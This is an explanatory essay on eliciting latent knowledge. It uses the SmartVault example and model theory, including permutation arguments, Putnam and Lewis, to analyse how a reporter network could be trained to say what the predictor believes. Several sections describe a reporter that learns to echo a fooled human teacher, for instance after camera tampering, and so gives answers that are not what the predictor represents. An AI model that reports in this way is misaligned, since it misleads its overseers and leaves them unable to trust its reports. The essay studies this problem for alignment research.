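# Interpreting what a learned model believes: truth, consistency with facts and intended meaning

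## What does it mean to say that a learned model believes something?

A learned model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules that someone wrote down. Most learned models today are neural networks. A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of arithmetic that depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. The intermediate results of the arithmetic are called activations. People who build and study these systems often talk about them as they would about a person, saying that a model knows that Paris is the capital of France or thinks that a pedestrian is about to cross. It is less obvious what would make such a claim correct, or how anyone could check it against the weights and activations.

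Philosophers classify belief as a propositional attitude, a stance towards something that can be true or false. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that understanding an AI system means finding its attitudes, not just the concepts active inside it. The same concepts would be active whether a system believes that lenders often turn down a certain group or has that outcome as a goal. He also distinguishes current judgements, which a network would hold in its activations, from standing beliefs, which it would hold in its weights.

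We attribute a belief to a network by pairing some of its numbers with a sentence. That sentence may be true under some way of pairing words with numbers, true of the world, or true under the particular pairing we had in mind when we asked. These are different standards, and attempts to read a network's beliefs go wrong when they aim at one and test for another.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the standard example. A building called the SmartVault protects a diamond. Its sensors and machinery are too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI system chooses the actions. The core of the system is a network called the predictor, which takes in the video so far from the vault's camera and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the system carries out those actions. The system then searches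 for actions whose predicted video looks good to people.

A video can look good even when the diamond is not safe, because some sequence of actions might replace the diamond with a fake or interfere with the camera. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives a simple example, in which a thief tapes a photo of the diamond over the lens and leaves with the real one. The person judging the video sees what looks like a safe diamond and marks the run a success. The thief has not outwitted the AI system, because its training favoured videos that people like and the photo produces one.

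Christiano and colleagues point out that the predictor seems to "know" about the tampering. It forecast the camera's picture correctly, and once the photo is up, that picture no longer depends on what is in the room, so something in the computation must reflect the photo. A single correct forecast is not enough to support this inference, because a network that had only learned that the camera nearly always shows a diamond would make the same forecast. The predictor must also get the other runs right, including those where the photo slips or the thief is clumsy.

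The proposal is to extract this information, if the predictor has it, by adding a second output to the network, called the reporter. The reporter reads the predictor's internal states and answers questions in English, such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" It is trained on example answers from a person, called the teacher. In simple runs, the teacher can follow everything that happens and answers correctly. In complicated runs, the teacher can't understand the actions and has to judge by the video alone, which looks the same whether it shows the diamond or a good enough photo of it. A reporter trained this way might learn to report what the predictor's states represent, or it might learn to give whatever answer the teacher would give. These two kinds of reporter give the same answers on every run that the teacher gets right.

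### What an interpretation is

The reporter's job resembles a problem that logicians have studied for about a century, which is how to connect sentences to the things they are about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* begins with sentences that are neither true nor false because information about their words is missing, such as "He is killing all of them." That sentence becomes a definite claim when someone adds that "he" is Alfonso Arblaster of Beetleford and "them" the pigeons in his loft. The added information is called an interpretation.

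*15.3 Predicate Calculus*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* (third edition, 2023), gives the formal version. An interpretation has three parts, ⟨D, φ, π⟩:

- D, the domain, is a non-empty set of things. They can be actual people and rooms as well as numbers or symbols.
- φ assigns to each name one thing in D.
- π assigns to each predicate a function that returns true or false for each thing in D, or for each ordered pair of things if the predicate relates two.

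Suppose a language has two names, *diamond* and *vault*, and one predicate, *in*. The domain contains a stone, a strongroom and a van parked outside. φ maps *diamond* to the stone and *vault* to the strongroom. Of the nine ordered pairs of these things, π(*in*) returns true only for ⟨stone, strongroom⟩. To evaluate *in*(*diamond*, *vault*), we replace each name with the thing it refers to and look up the pair. The sentence is true under this interpretation, and *in*(*vault*, *diamond*) is false.

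There are two ways to make the first sentence false. One is to let *vault* name the van, so that the pair to look up becomes ⟨stone, van⟩. The other is to keep the names and change π(*in*) so that it returns true only for ⟨stone, van⟩, as it should if somebody has loaded the stone into the van. We would call the first a change in what a word means and the second a change in where the diamond is, but the formal definition draws no such line. It just has two different interpretations, with the sentence false under both. Over this small domain there are nine ways to assign the two names and 2⁹ = 512 ways to assign the predicate, hence 4,608 interpretations, and exactly half of them make the sentence true. (Longer lists of sentences turn out to be easy to satisfy as well.)

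An interpretation that makes every sentence in a set true is called a satisfying interpretation, or a "model" of the sentences. This sense of "model" is unrelated to learned models. Truth under a given interpretation is called model-theoretic truth, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as "parasitic on plain ordinary truth". A sentence is true in an interpretation if it is true when read that way, even though the reading may be one that no speaker had in mind. If a sentence already had a meaning and an interpretation misreads it but still makes it true, logicians call that interpretation an unintended model.

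### The designer's interpretation and the computer's sentences

Knowledge engineers build reasoning systems by writing facts and rules in logic, and they know the intended reading because they chose it. In their textbook, Poole and Mackworth describe how the designer picks a world to represent, pairs names with things in it and predicates with relations, writes sentences that are true on that reading, and finally asks the system questions. The computer receives nothing until the designer writes the sentences, so the earlier choices exist only in the designer's head or, at best, in the documentation. Suggestive names do not help the machine. Poole and Mackworth compare a rule about grandfathers with a line of nonsense about slithy toves and remark that, as far as the computer is concerned, one has no more meaning than the other.

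A computer can derive true answers from a designer's sentences without knowing what the designer meant by them. Suppose the designer enters two facts and a rule: Kim is in room 123; room 123 is part of the computer science building; anything in a part of a place is in that place. It follows that Kim is in the building, because every interpretation that satisfies the three sentences also makes this one true. The designer's own interpretation is among them, so the designer can rely on the answer. Room 023 is also part of the building in the designer's world, but this doesn't follow from the three sentences, because another interpretation satisfies them and makes it false. The computer cannot tell which of the two interpretations the designer meant. As *5.1 Propositions*, from the textbook's second edition, puts it, "The computer does not have access to the intended interpretation". If the designer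 enters false sentences, even the answers that follow from them may be false.

People have to supply the meaning. *15.2 Symbols and Semantics* describes a computer that takes in and puts out symbols, and a user who reads the output according to the meanings in their own head.

By contrast, nobody wrote a trained predictor's internal states as sentences or decided beforehand what any of them would stand for. The vault's designers know what they mean by "diamond", but they do not know which activations, if any, correspond to it. The textbook's second edition claims that computers do not know what their symbols mean, but it applies this only to machines without perception or the ability to act. Unlike the knowledge engineer's computer, the predictor receives a video stream, so its states may be connected to diamonds through the camera, whatever anyone intended.

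### From words to states, and from states to the world

The vault example therefore involves two mappings, which discussions often confuse. The first, the reporter's dictionary, maps our words to the predictor's internal states. The second maps those states to the things they stand for. Chalmers uses the word "representation" only for internal entities that have this second relation to something in the world, such as Paris or cats, not for patterns of activity in general.

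The dictionary can involve computation rather than a simple list. Christiano and colleagues imagine a person who thinks of the diamond's location as one of a few options: inside the vault, inside a robber's pack, or out of the country. The predictor might instead have a separate variable for every point in space, recording what is at that point. A small computation can then translate between the two by searching the points for the diamond and checking which of the person's options covers that place. This links the person's words to the predictor's states, but it assumes that the variable for each point records what is there. Whether it does depends on how the predictor relates to the vault, not on the choice of dictionary.

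In the logician's sense, the dictionary is an interpretation of English whose domain is the set of the predictor's states. Ordinary usage supplies another interpretation, whose domain includes stones and rooms. We want the dictionary that fits ordinary usage, pairing "diamond" with whatever states stand for diamonds. To find it, we already need some idea of what the states stand for.

A state can also represent something incorrectly. Chalmers mentions a thermostat that plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees. If the room is actually at 55, the representation is wrong, but a correct dictionary would still translate it as "60 degrees".

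### Three ways for one sentence to be true

The sentence "the diamond is in the vault" can be true in three senses during one run of the system. It has *model-theoretic truth* under a given dictionary if the states that the dictionary pairs with "diamond" and "vault" stand in the relation it pairs with "in", whether or not anyone intended that dictionary. It has *factual truth* if the diamond is actually in the vault. It is true under the *intended interpretation*, which pairs each word with the predictor's representation of what the word refers to, if the predictor represents the diamond as being in the vault. For a knowledge engineer, factual truth and truth under the intended interpretation coincide because the intended interpretation is directly about the world. Here they can differ because the purpose is to interpret a predictor, which can be wrong.

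In each of the following runs the camera shows a diamond on its pedestal. The teacher answers yes, and so does the reporter.

In the tampered camera case, a thief has taped up the photo and taken the diamond, and the predictor's states represent both events. But the reporter's dictionary pairs "diamond" with the state for a diamond-shaped patch in the picture, "vault" with the state for the whole picture, and "in" with appearing inside it. On that reading, "the diamond is in the vault" is true, even though the predictor correctly represents the diamond as gone.

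*Mistaken predictor.* The reporter uses the intended dictionary, but the thief has left a glass copy by a trick unlike anything in the predictor's training, and the predictor represents the real stone as still in place. The sentence is true under that dictionary but false in fact.

In the *scrambled dictionary* case, the predictor wrongly represents the thief as having taken the diamond and left a copy. In fact, the thief gave up and the diamond never moved. The reporter's dictionary pairs "diamond" with the predictor's representation of the pedestal, which is in the vault, so the sentence "The diamond is in the vault" comes out true. The sentence also happens to be true in fact, but it is false under the intended interpretation.

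| Run | True under the reporter's dictionary | True in fact | True under the intended interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered camera | yes | no | no |
| Mistaken predictor | yes | no | yes |
| Scrambled dictionary | yes | yes | no |

The teacher gives the same answers in all of these runs, because the video is the same. Opening the vault would rightly expose the reporter in the run with the tampered camera. But it would wrongly count against the reporter that accurately described a mistaken predictor's view, and in favour of the one with the scrambled dictionary, which reported the opposite of what the predictor believed.

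### "Belief" as a provisional word

All this assumes that the predictor has a view that someone could get backwards. Christiano and colleagues use the word "know" for having such a view, and write that they "don't pretend to have a formal definition". Instead, they offer working criteria for recognising clear cases. The question should be about something definite in the world, with effects that people roughly understand. Some feature of the network's computation should correlate robustly with that thing, and the correlation should be part of why the network predicts well. This last condition excludes a network that predicts a diamond by default, because none of its accuracy comes from tracking the photo. The criteria are not necessary conditions, and nobody could run them as a test on an arbitrary network. Until there is something better, they leave the decision to human judgement.

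Others use the word "belief" more broadly. Chalmers proposes "generalized" propositional attitudes, which a thermostat could have, so that research can proceed without settling whether AI systems have minds. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, find that belief is a useful abstraction for predicting what highly capable language models will do, but leave open whether being useful in this way is what makes something a belief. Philosophical tests of belief address when a system counts as having beliefs. Until those tests have been considered, "the predictor believes that the diamond is in the vault" is shorthand for saying that its internal states represent the diamond as being there and that its forecasts depend on this representation.

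## Why can almost any set of answers be made true by reinterpretation?

We learn little about a reporter's dictionary from one answer, because half of the possible dictionaries might give the same answer. Further answers rule out more dictionaries, but even a long list of answers may not leave only the intended one. In a small world, we can count how many are left.

### Counting the interpretations of a small world

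In a small example, the domain has four objects: a stone, the pedestal it stands on, a polished car parked outside and a brick next to the car. The language has one name, *d*, which we read as "the diamond", and two predicates, V for "in the vault" and S for "shiny". The name can refer to any of the four objects. Each predicate can be true of any subset of them, and four objects have 2⁴ = 16 subsets, so there are 4 × 16 × 16 = 1,024 interpretations.

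Suppose the teacher gives three answers:

- The diamond is in the vault: V(*d*).
- The diamond is shiny: S(*d*).
- Something in the vault is not shiny: ∃x(V(x) ∧ ¬S(x)), where ∃x means "for some x".

The name *d* can refer to any of the four objects, and that object must be in the vault and shiny. Each of the other three objects can be in or out of the vault and shiny or dull, which gives 4³ = 64 arrangements. The third answer is false only if none of these three is both in the vault and dull, which leaves three options for each object, or 3³ = 27 arrangements. So 64 − 27 = 37 arrangements satisfy all three answers for each choice of *d*, and 4 × 37 = 148 interpretations remain.

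Now the teacher adds that exactly two things are in the vault. The diamond can be any of the four objects, and the dull object beside it can be any of the remaining three. The other two objects are outside, and each can be shiny or dull, so 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 48 interpretations remain.

Finally, the teacher says that exactly two things are outside the vault and that just one of them is shiny. The four objects now have the four different combinations of V and S. This description is complete, meaning that it settles whether each sentence written with *d*, V and S is true. It still leaves 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 interpretations, one for each way of distributing the four combinations among the four objects. The table compares the interpretation we intend with one of the other 23, which moves every role to the next object.

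| Object | As intended | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Stone | named *d*, in V and S | in neither |
| Pedestal | in V only | named *d*, in V and S |
| Car | in S only | in V only |
| Brick | in neither | in S only |

After the move, "the diamond" names the pedestal, "in the vault" is true of the pedestal and the car, and "shiny" is true of the pedestal and the brick. All the teacher's answers are still true. A richer vocabulary would not help. If we add a predicate for "heavy", we can interpret it in 16 ways, so the 24 interpretations become 384. Even if the teacher then tells us everything about which objects are heavy, we only get back to 24.

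### Why a permutation changes no truth values

We can turn any of the 24 interpretations into any other by permuting the objects, so every sentence has the same truth value under all of them. The same is true in every domain and for every vocabulary.

To prove this, let I be any interpretation with domain D. Let h be a permutation of D, meaning that h sends each object in D to an object in D, and exactly one object is sent to each object in D. Define a new interpretation Iʰ as follows. If a name refers to *a* in I, it refers to h(*a*) in Iʰ. A predicate is true of h(*a*₁), …, h(*a*ₙ) in Iʰ exactly when it is true of *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ in I. We want to show that every sentence has the same truth value in I and Iʰ.

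Sentences such as "something is shiny" contain variables, so we also need a rule for those. Whenever x stands for *a* in I, let it stand for h(*a*) in Iʰ. We can then work up from the simplest sentences:

1. V(*d*) is true in I if V is true of the object that *d* names. By the definition of Iʰ, that is exactly when V(*d*) is true in Iʰ. The same reasoning covers predicates that relate several things. A statement that two things are identical also keeps its truth value, because h never sends two objects to the same one.
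2. The truth of a sentence built with "not", "and" or "or" depends only on the truth of its parts, which has not changed.
3. If some object *a* makes "x is shiny" true in I, then h(*a*) makes it true in Iʰ. In the other direction, any object that makes it true in Iʰ is h(*a*) for some *a*, because h leaves nothing out, and that *a* makes it true in I. So "for some x" sentences keep their truth values, whatever follows "for some x". "For every x" sentences do too, because "everything is shiny" means that it is not the case that something is not shiny.

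Every sentence is built up in finitely many steps like these, so every sentence keeps its truth value.

*The Limits of Realism* (Button, 2013) traces permutation arguments back to Gottlob Frege in 1893. Their one exception is that a permutation may leave a trivial interpretation unchanged. If the language has no names and every predicate is true of everything or of nothing, exchanging objects makes no difference.

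The proof also works if h maps the objects to a different set of the same size. We could replace the stone, pedestal, car and brick with four numbers, or with four activations in a neural network, and use h to reinterpret the names and predicates. Every sentence about the vault would then keep its truth value when read as a sentence about those numbers or activations.

### Larger domains

So far we have started from an interpretation that makes the sentences true and produced others from it. The completeness theorem, which Kurt Gödel proved in 1930, guarantees that such a starting interpretation exists for any set of first-order sentences from which no contradiction follows. First-order logic has names, predicates, "and", "or", "not", and the phrases "for some thing" and "for every thing". Button adds that if we can number the sentences 1, 2, 3 and so on, they are all true under some interpretation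 whose domain contains only whole numbers. So a false story about diamonds and thieves, if it is consistent, can be read as a true description of numbers.

The Löwenheim–Skolem theorems concern the size of the domain. Infinite sets come in different sizes. The set of whole numbers is the smallest, and the set of real numbers is larger. If sentences that we can number have a satisfying interpretation with an infinite domain, the downward theorem implies that they have one whose domain is only as large as the set of whole numbers. The upward theorem implies that they also have satisfying interpretations of every larger infinite size.

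Putnam's *Models and Reality* (1980) starts from an apparent paradox. In standard set theory, one can prove that the real numbers outnumber the whole numbers. Yet if the theory is consistent, some interpretation that satisfies it has no more objects than there are whole numbers. Both can hold because "the real numbers outnumber the whole numbers" is true in an interpretation if nothing *in its domain* pairs them off, even if a pairing exists outside it. So even a sentence that seems to be about the size of a set does not fix that size.

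The answers themselves can limit the size of the domain. If "exactly four things exist" is on the list, the domain must have four objects. Other lists, such as "every moment has a later one; no moment is later than itself; whatever is later than a later moment is later still", require an infinite domain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Model-Theoretic Argument and the Completeness Theorem* states the theorems for a logic without an identity sign, which cannot express "exactly four things exist". The theorems also hold with an identity sign, but the Löwenheim–Skolem theorems then let us change the size of a domain only if it is infinite.

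### From Newman to Putnam

Philosophers met a version of this problem in the 1920s. Bertrand Russell held that all our empirical knowledge in physics is about structure, a view that Landini (2018), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, calls structural realism. On this view, we can learn how the unseen causes of our experience are arranged, but not what they are or which relations hold between them. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, objected that we would then know almost nothing about the world except how many things are in it.

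For example, a purely structural claim about the four-object world would be that *some* object and *some* two properties fit the complete description. Any four marbles make this true. If we call them A, B, C and D, the object can be A, one property can be membership of the set {A, B}, and the other can be membership of {A, C}. So we learn from the structural claim only that there are four things.

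Putnam used the same kind of construction against the view that even an ideal scientific theory might be false. Such a theory agrees with every observation, and scientists could not rationally improve it. Since the theory is consistent, some interpretation makes it true. That interpretation might be about numbers, but we can replace the numbers that stand in for observable things with the things themselves, and let words such as "red" and "touches" apply to them correctly. Words such as "electron" refer to whatever the interpretation assigns to them. The resulting interpretation agrees with every observation and still makes the whole theory true. Putnam asks what else could make an interpretation the intended one. If nothing else could, the ideal theory is true on every intended interpretation, and it makes no sense to suppose that it is false.

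Putnam extended the argument to minds. Many psychologists think of the brain as a computer working in an inner language. If the brain's understanding of that language consists entirely of a program for using it, and the program refers only to what is inside the brain, Putnam cannot see how the symbols could stand for anything outside. The same question applies to a predictor's states, though a predictor also receives input from a camera.

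Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, restated the argument as a refutation of *global descriptivism*, a theory of reference. Suppose a detective says that Jack the Ripper did this, that and the other. The name then refers to whoever did those things. This works because the rest of the detective's words already have meanings. The detective could introduce two names together, for a pair of murderers, in the same way. According to global descriptivism, our whole vocabulary gets its meaning like this, all at once, and the intended interpretation is whichever one makes our total theory of the world true.

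With the whole vocabulary open, no old words are left to constrain the new ones. Lewis's premise is that "(almost) any world can satisfy (almost) any theory", so if global descriptivism were right, our theories could hardly ever be false. He compares the view to a man who answers every counterexample to his theory by saying that he meant his words in such a way that there would be none. Lewis concludes that global descriptivism is not the whole story, and that something besides the truth of our sentences must help to determine what they mean. (His own suggestion is that some things are more eligible to be referred to than others.)

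Lewis's version needs less logic than Putnam's. A consistent theory has an interpretation that makes it true, and we can copy that interpretation onto any domain with enough objects. The only exceptions are inconsistent theories and worlds with too few things. Lewis also notes that the argument doesn't depend on the theory being ideal, so it works equally well for a bad theory that is consistent.

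In a reply to both, van Fraassen (1997), in *Putnam's Paradox*, argued that the paradox disappears when the language is our own. He imagines a theory on which infinitely many things are water. If the world is infinite, some interpretation makes the theory true. But if there are only finitely many water molecules, the theory is false, because "water" means water. We can reject any interpretation on which it means something else, since we are entitled to use our own words to say what they refer to. An anthropologist who has only recordings of an unknown language cannot do this, and van Fraassen accepts that no number of recordings would determine a unique translation.

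### What a reporter learns from answers alone

A reporter in training is in a position similar to the anthropologist's, because the training process receives only the predictor's states and the teacher's answers. Our understanding of the word "diamond" does not help, because we cannot identify the right states.

Training adjusts the reporter until its answers match the teacher's. The reporter's dictionary is an interpretation, so training amounts to searching for one that makes the teacher's answers true, as global descriptivism prescribes. A human translator can check a doubtful sentence with speakers of both languages, but here only the teacher provides corrections. If the reporter pairs "diamond" with the wrong states, the predictor provides no correction.

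The intended dictionary would at least tie for the best score if the teacher were always right, but the teacher is sometimes wrong. In the tampered camera case, the intended dictionary gives the answer "no", which training counts as an error. The picture dictionary, which pairs "diamond" with a patch in the picture, gives the answer "yes", which training counts as correct. If the teacher was fooled in 100 of 10,000 training runs and right in the rest, the intended dictionary would score 99% and the picture dictionary could score 100%, so training for accuracy would favour the picture dictionary.

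How much we learn by testing the reporter on held-out answers depends on the questions. Any interpretation that makes all the training answers true also makes true every sentence that follows logically from them, even if the interpretation is a scrambled dictionary that pairs words with the wrong states. For example, "the diamond is in the vault" and "the diamond is shiny" together imply that something in the vault is shiny. All 148 interpretations that satisfied the teacher's first three answers also make this sentence true, so testing the reporter on it cannot rule out any of them.

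A question whose answer doesn't follow from the earlier answers can rule out some wrong interpretations. After the teacher's fourth answer, 48 interpretations were left. If we ask whether anything outside the vault is shiny, the answer is "yes" under 36 of them and "no" under 12. The correct answer is "yes", which eliminates the 12. But the remaining 36 include the 23 permutations of the intended interpretation, and no later question will remove those.

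### Which scrambled dictionaries matter

A permutation doesn't change the reporter's answers if we apply it to the whole dictionary and keep it fixed across all runs. By the proof above, every sentence then has the same truth value in each run as under the intended dictionary, including runs in which the teacher is fooled. The reporter's answer would therefore be that the diamond was gone whenever the predictor represented it as gone. We would be wrong about which states the reporter's words referred to, but all its answers would be the ones we wanted.

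The reporter may work the same way inside under either dictionary. To decide whether the permuted "in the vault" is true of the permuted "diamond", we undo the permutation and check the diamond's original states. A reporter that outputs only "yes" or "no" can skip applying the permutation and undoing it, so a single computation may fit both dictionaries. The choice between them matters if we want to know what a particular state represents, for example because we plan to change it, but not if we only want to know whether to send the guards.

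The dangerous dictionaries match the intended one on the training answers but differ elsewhere. The picture dictionary is one example. Another pairs "diamond" with the pedestal's states but keeps the intended meaning of "in the vault", so it is not a permutation of the whole dictionary. It gives the right answer as long as the diamond and the pedestal stay together, but a single obvious theft would show that it is wrong.

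### From logic to networks

The theorems guarantee that an interpretation exists when nothing restricts the choice. A real reporter has a limited number of weights, must answer questions about many runs, and is usually trained with a penalty for complexity (regularisation). We need to ask how much of the argument still holds under these restrictions.

The size of the domain makes little difference. A network running on a computer has finitely many possible states, so it could not provide an infinite domain, but the teacher's answers about a vault do not require one. A dictionary can use combinations of units as its objects, and a thousand on-off units have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ joint states.

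A real reporter also may not have a dictionary of words. Button considers philosophers who require only that something make each true sentence true, without matching its individual words to things. He shows that this view makes it easier to reassign truth. A neural reporter can likewise learn to respond to whole questions. It might answer "yes" to both a sentence and its negation, which no interpretation could make true together. Unless something in the training prevents this, the reporter has more freedom than the logician's dictionary allows.

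A reporter's limited capacity weakens the claim that almost any set of answers can be matched. Suppose a very simple reporter multiplies each of n activations by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "yes" if the total is positive. If there are n training runs and no run's activations are a weighted sum of the others', the reporter can reproduce any pattern of answers, because finding the weights means solving n equations with n unknowns. Once there are many more runs than activations, it cannot reproduce most patterns.

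However, a teacher's answers are not arbitrary. They mostly depend on how the video looks, which is what the predictor is meant to predict. The predictor's states therefore already contain the information needed to match a fooled teacher, perhaps in a form that is easier to read than the location of the diamond. A small reporter might have room for the picture dictionary but not for the intended one.

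A scrambled dictionary is much less likely to work by luck if it has to work in every run. If the reporter's weights take up p bits of memory, there are at most 2ᵖ possible reporters. Suppose each bad one matches any given answer with probability one half, independently of the other answers. After N answers, we should expect at most 2ᵖ/2ᴺ bad reporters to remain, which is less than one once N exceeds p. This is a strong reply to the worry that bad reporters will match by accident.

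The argument assumes that errors are independent, which is false for the dictionaries that matter most. The picture dictionary matches the teacher for the same reason every time, so adding more runs judged by the same teacher from the same video gives it more chances to be marked right. It would help to add runs in which the picture differs from what actually happened to the diamond and the teacher knows it, such as a clumsy theft that leaves the edge of the photo visible. Even then, the reporter might learn only to treat visible edges as a sign of theft. Ordinary training also doesn't force the reporter to keep one dictionary. It reads the states afresh in each run and could construct a new dictionary for each one if it had the capacity.

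**Regularisation** penalises complex dictionaries, such as those that need a long list of exceptions or interpret every word by way of unrelated states. It therefore removes many of the interpretations whose existence the theorems guarantee. But it favours the simplest dictionary that fits, which may not be the intended one. In the example with 100 fooled answers, it would have to penalise the picture dictionary more than the intended dictionary, by enough to outweigh the intended dictionary's 100 extra errors. It could easily penalise the intended dictionary more instead, if reading the predicted picture is simpler than working out where the diamond is.

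Even if a scrambled dictionary exists, training might not find it. Van Fraassen makes a similar point against Putnam, who writes as if we could pick a mapping between words and the world once we know that there is one. Many mappings give coordinates to the surface of a perfectly uniform sphere, but we cannot choose one, because no point stands out as the north pole. A network does not have this problem, because its activations come in a fixed order and a reporter can treat each one differently. But training improves the weights in small steps, so it may never reach a particular bizarre solution. This is a good reason to doubt that reporters will learn the strange interpretations that logicians build from whole numbers. They could still learn the picture dictionary, because each small step towards it improves the match with the teacher.

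## Is the aim to learn the facts or to learn what the model believes?

The picture dictionary does well in training because it reproduces the teacher's mistakes. It would lose that advantage if an inspector opened the vault after each run and scored the reporter against the facts. But the intended dictionary reports what the predictor believes, so it would then score worse whenever the predictor was wrong. That penalty is appropriate only if we want to learn about the vault rather than about the predictor.

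### What it takes for a belief to match the facts

*The Useful Idea of Truth* explains factual truth with a test that psychologists give to young children. Sally hides a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. The psychologist then asks where Sally will look when she comes back. Children under about four say the box, because that is where the marble is. Older children say the basket. They keep track of Sally's belief separately from the marble's actual location, so they can notice when the two differ. On the correspondence theory of truth, Sally's belief is true if it corresponds to how things are and false otherwise.

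The word "corresponds" is harder to define. The logician Alfred Tarski described truth with a schema: "p" is true if and only if p. For example, "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. Demski (2022), in *ELK Thought Dump*, objects that this only names the correspondence "true" without explaining what it is. We can apply the schema to "the diamond is in the vault" because we understand the sentence and can repeat it after "if and only if". With a pattern of activations, we can't complete the schema until we translate the pattern into a sentence we understand.

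Philosophers sometimes imagine a radical interpreter, who knows all the relevant physical facts and has to work out what a language means. Demski thinks this assumes too much. To describe someone who sees reality directly, we would have to specify what reality consists of, and our theory of meaning would then depend on getting that right. He instead imagines two ordinary agents, Alice and Bob. Alice wants to judge whether Bob's beliefs are true, but can compare them only with her own.

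Even this comparison requires a shared language. Suppose Bob faces north and Alice sits opposite him, facing south. Bob thinks the lamp is on the left and Alice thinks it is on the right. They agree, because both beliefs translate into "the lamp is to the west". Demski calls "left" and "right" first-person language, and he uses *third-person perspective* for a language that many agents can translate their beliefs into. Alice can translate both beliefs into such a language and judge Bob's true if it is the same as hers. The predictor starts with only a first-person perspective, because its training scores only forecasts of its own camera. On this account, the reporter's job is to translate that perspective into our third-person language.

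A reader's comment below Demski's essay objects that his account covers only agreement between Alice and Bob, not whether Bob's beliefs correspond to reality. Demski himself leaves objective truth, which is independent of any agent, unexplained. An example in *The Useful Idea of Truth* shows why we need it. People who believe they can fly may step off a cliff expecting to be safe, but only the truth of that belief could save them. If Alice and Bob agree that they can fly, they will both fall. Demski's account describes well how anyone judges a belief, by comparing it with another belief. Even the inspector who opens the vault has only a belief about what is inside, because the shiny stone he sees might be glass. It would still be a mistake to define factual truth as agreement.

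### Truthfulness and honesty

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines the two targets formally. It uses causal diagrams, in which variables stand for features of the world and arrows run from causes to effects. One diagram, M\*, contains the true causes and probabilities, and another, Mᴬ, contains the ones the agent believes in. The agent observes the values *o* of some variables, and somebody asks it about another variable, Y.

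- The answer y is **truthful** if Y = y.
- The answer y is **honest** if the agent considers no other value more probable. In symbols, Prᴬ(Y = y | *o*) ≥ Prᴬ(Y = y′ | *o*) for every possible value y′, where Prᴬ is the probability according to Mᴬ.

An honest answer is therefore the agent's best guess. An agent that thinks there is a 51% chance that the diamond is in the vault is honest if it answers "yes", though the owner might prefer to hear the percentage. We can apply the definitions to the vault by treating the predictor and reporter as one agent that has the predictor's beliefs and gives the reporter's answers. Friedl and colleagues also assume that both diagrams contain the same variables and that each question clearly refers to one variable, so their definitions don't cover predictors whose concepts differ from ours.

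Their example is a football referee who relies on a linesman to decide whether a player is offside. The linesman is right 99% of the time. If he makes a mistake and the referee repeats it, the referee is honest but not truthful. Adding a crooked referee, who believes the linesman but announces the opposite, gives all four combinations of honest or dishonest and truthful or untruthful.

| | Truthful | Not truthful |
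|---|---|---|
| **Honest** | The linesman is right and the referee repeats the call | The linesman is wrong and the referee repeats the call |
| **Not honest** | The linesman is wrong and the crooked referee reverses the call | The linesman is right and the crooked referee reverses the call |

The mistaken predictor case belongs in the top right, because the reporter passes on a false belief. The scrambled dictionary belongs in the bottom left, because its answer is true but the opposite of what the predictor believes. The tampered camera belongs in the bottom right.

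### When an honest answer is always true

Friedl and colleagues attribute honest mistakes to either a lack of information or a misunderstanding of the information available. The trusting referee lacks information, and nobody in his position could have done better. Another referee has all the information he needs, because his linesmen are never wrong, but he believes they have taken bribes. When they correctly report that a goal was onside, he discounts the report and rules it offside. Friedl and colleagues prove that an agent with enough information and capability is honest exactly when it is truthful.

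An agent has enough information about Y if whatever it observes makes one value of Y the most likely, and that value is the true one with probability 1. The observations would then leave no doubt about Y for anyone who knew M\*, so a linesman who is right 99% of the time is not good enough.

They measure capability by regret, which is how much an agent's expected score falls short of the best possible. The regret has to stay below some bound δ under all the changes of circumstances that the theorem considers, not just the ones that came up in training. By an earlier theorem of Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, an agent with such low regret must have a nearly correct causal picture of its environment. The rest of the proof is short:

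1. The observations settle the value of Y, so the true probabilities are 1 for the true value and 0 for all others.
2. The agent's probabilities differ from these by at most Cδ, where C is a constant that depends on the environment. It therefore gives the true value a probability of at least 1 − Cδ.
3. If Cδ is less than ½, the true value gets more than half of the probability and is the agent's best guess. The honest answer is then the truthful one.

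If C were 10, any regret below 0.05 would be low enough. The theorem covers almost all environments that meet two further conditions. The best policy must vary with the circumstances, and the agent's answer must not affect anything else that its score depends on. The vault could easily violate the second condition, because if people carry out a plan only when the reporter answers "yes", the answer helps determine where the diamond ends up.

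The theorem also doesn't help with the glass copy, the case where we have to choose between the two targets. An honest answer about the copy can be false, either because nothing in the predictor's input distinguishes it from the real stone or because the predictor isn't capable enough to use the information that does.

Rewarding the truth can nevertheless produce honesty in an agent that makes mistakes. Suppose an infallible video review checks the trusting referee's decisions after the match, and he earns a bonus for each correct one. His best policy is to announce whatever he thinks most likely, so he will be honest even when he is wrong. It might seem that we could aim at the facts and get the predictor's beliefs for free. But the referee is reporting his own beliefs, whereas a reporter reads the states of another network. If the reporter learned that the predictor tends to overlook glass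 copies, it would score better by correcting for this than by translating faithfully. The review must also be infallible, or at least free of mistakes that the agent can learn to predict. (Friedl and colleagues prove that even perfect feedback during training may not be enough to guarantee honesty.)

### Arguments against aiming at the facts

Factual truth has no formal definition comparable to the logician's definition of truth under an interpretation. Training needs a score that a computer can calculate, so in practice we would have to use substitutes for the truth, such as inspectors' verdicts. Aiming at beliefs instead would not avoid this difficulty, because belief is no easier to formalise. Friedl and colleagues can define truthfulness as Y = y only because they assume that each question already picks out the right variable, and they assume the same when they define honesty. Without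 that assumption, we would have to explain what makes an internal state a belief about the diamond.

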